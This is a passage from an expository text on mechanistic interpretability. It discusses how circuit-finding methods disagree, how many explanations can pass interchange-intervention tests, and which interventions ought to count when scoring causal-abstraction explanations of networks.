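Heads and blocks seem to have low specificity because circuits for different tasks share many of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that every task needs. If so, the overlap could be a real property of the model and not a flaw in the method.

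But the choice of method also had a large effect. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared on average 23% of their combined components. With the first method, circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The circuit a researcher reports for a task may therefore depend as much on the selection method as on the model.

### Different explanations can pass the same tests

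Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a small network pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on "exclusive or" and tested every circuit in it. With the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits gave the right answer on every test input. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched for neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables, and found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

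These totals overstate the disagreement about the algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Still, the two algorithms they tested can't both be the only correct explanation. As they increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the smallest circuit didn't reliably leave a single explanation.

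*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits that researchers can obtain through different defensible choices of analysis, and found that these competing explanations were not functionally interchangeable.

Even when IIA is perfect, it can also be unclear what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They found an alignment with 100% IIA for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the aligned representation into two parts, one for each word. The model seemed to have stored the two words together without yet computing the relation between them.

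The freedom to choose an alignment causes a deeper problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for any desired output, each layer has an activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated alignment can then translate each swap into an activation that gives the predicted answer. The test can therefore succeed because of the alignment, and it reveals almost nothing about the network.

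Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that training can find such alignments. With a flexible non-linear alignment, they reached an IIA of 100% on the task with two names in language models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. Linear alignments came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Restricting the alignment to single neurons or linear combinations therefore makes the test informative, but it also assumes that the network stores its variables in that form.

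### Which interventions should count?

Network B fails three swaps because of a hidden pathway that no input activates. Researchers disagree about whether such failures should count against an explanation.

One view is that every clamp counts as a test, because the weights determine an output for every state, including states that never occur. The strict definition of constructive abstraction follows this view. Wu and colleagues also follow it when they describe the routes that patching exposes as "simply facts about how networks work". The best argument for it is that an explanation of a mechanism should show what depends on what, and dependence concerns what would happen under a change, even one that never happens by itself. Networks A and B differ in this way, and no test limited to natural states can reveal the difference. It also matters when editing the network, since anyone who expected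 deleting h2 from Network B to change its answer on (1, 1) would be wrong.

The main objection is that hardly any explanation could pass. A sensible explanation of Network A failed when h2 was clamped to 0.5, and a large network allows far more clamps. If an explanation has to pass on all of them, the only one that can may be the network's own list of equations, which explains nothing. Supporters can answer that a partial score is enough. But a partial score is an average, so someone has to decide how often each clamp appears in it, and the network's weights don't determine that.

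The opposing view is that an explanation should account only for effects the network itself produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz defend a version of this for learned patches, and call an effect inflated if it is larger than that of copying the whole state at the same place. They argue that an explanation describes what the network does with its inputs, so an effect that exists only because of how researchers trained the patch doesn't belong in it. They point to published results in which patching part of the state scores higher than copying all of it, which is hard to explain if the scores measure what the network computes. On one benchmark, the scores for distributed alignment search were typically two to three times those for copying the whole state. In another study, a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8%, where copying everything scores exactly 100%.

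Taken strictly, however, this view rules out most single-neuron experiments, including any patch that changes only h2 in Network A. Copying the whole hidden layer keeps the state natural, but it has the same effect as changing the input and can't show what each neuron contributes.

Most researchers compromise by requiring natural values instead of natural states. Sutter and colleagues call interventions that meet this requirement input-restricted. The rule still allows h2 = 0 on (1, 1). It also allows values from runs that already contain a patch. Geiger and colleagues call these recursive interchange interventions in *Causal Abstraction*. In Network A, no input raises p above 1, but patching h2 = 0 into a run on (1, 1) raises it to 2, and a second patch could then copy that 2 into another run. The rule doesn't exclude empty explanations either, because the theorem about arbitrary alignments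 already assumes the rule.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that much of this disagreement goes away once researchers state what the explanation is for. The three failed swaps are weak evidence against a claim about how Network B computes "exclusive or" on its usual inputs, because they all depend on g, but they refute a claim about what will happen when someone removes or patches h2. Wu and colleagues similarly limit their claim, writing that an explanation with an IIA of 100% is faithful "under the set of interventions we perform".

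### Why the set of interventions must be stated

The same explanation can look excellent or poor depending on which interventions the researcher performs. The digit-classifier experiment by Asiaee, described earlier, shows this for several ways of simplifying the network. These are the results for copies with 256 neurons in the second hidden layer, when each neuron had a 10% or a 50% chance of taking its value from a second image:

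| How the copy was made | Agreement, 10% swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the neurons that varied least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging neurons with weighted sums | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing neurons at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

A 10% chance changes about 26 of the 256 neurons, and a 50% chance changes about 128. In the 10% test, even a copy with half its neurons removed at random agrees with the original 95.4% of the time, probably because most of the activations come from the first image and both networks still recognise that digit. This test therefore mainly shows that the copy is still a good classifier when a few neurons change. The 50% test is a better check on whether the copy combines information from its neurons as the original does, but it also creates mixtures of two images that are further from what the network normally processes.

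How researchers score agreement also matters more in the harsher test. With swap chances of up to 20%, Asiaee found no statistically detectable difference between three scoring methods. At 50%, one copy scored 67.4% when only the final answers had to match, and 57.8% on a measure that compared predicted probabilities. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several sets of interventions, from weak to strong.
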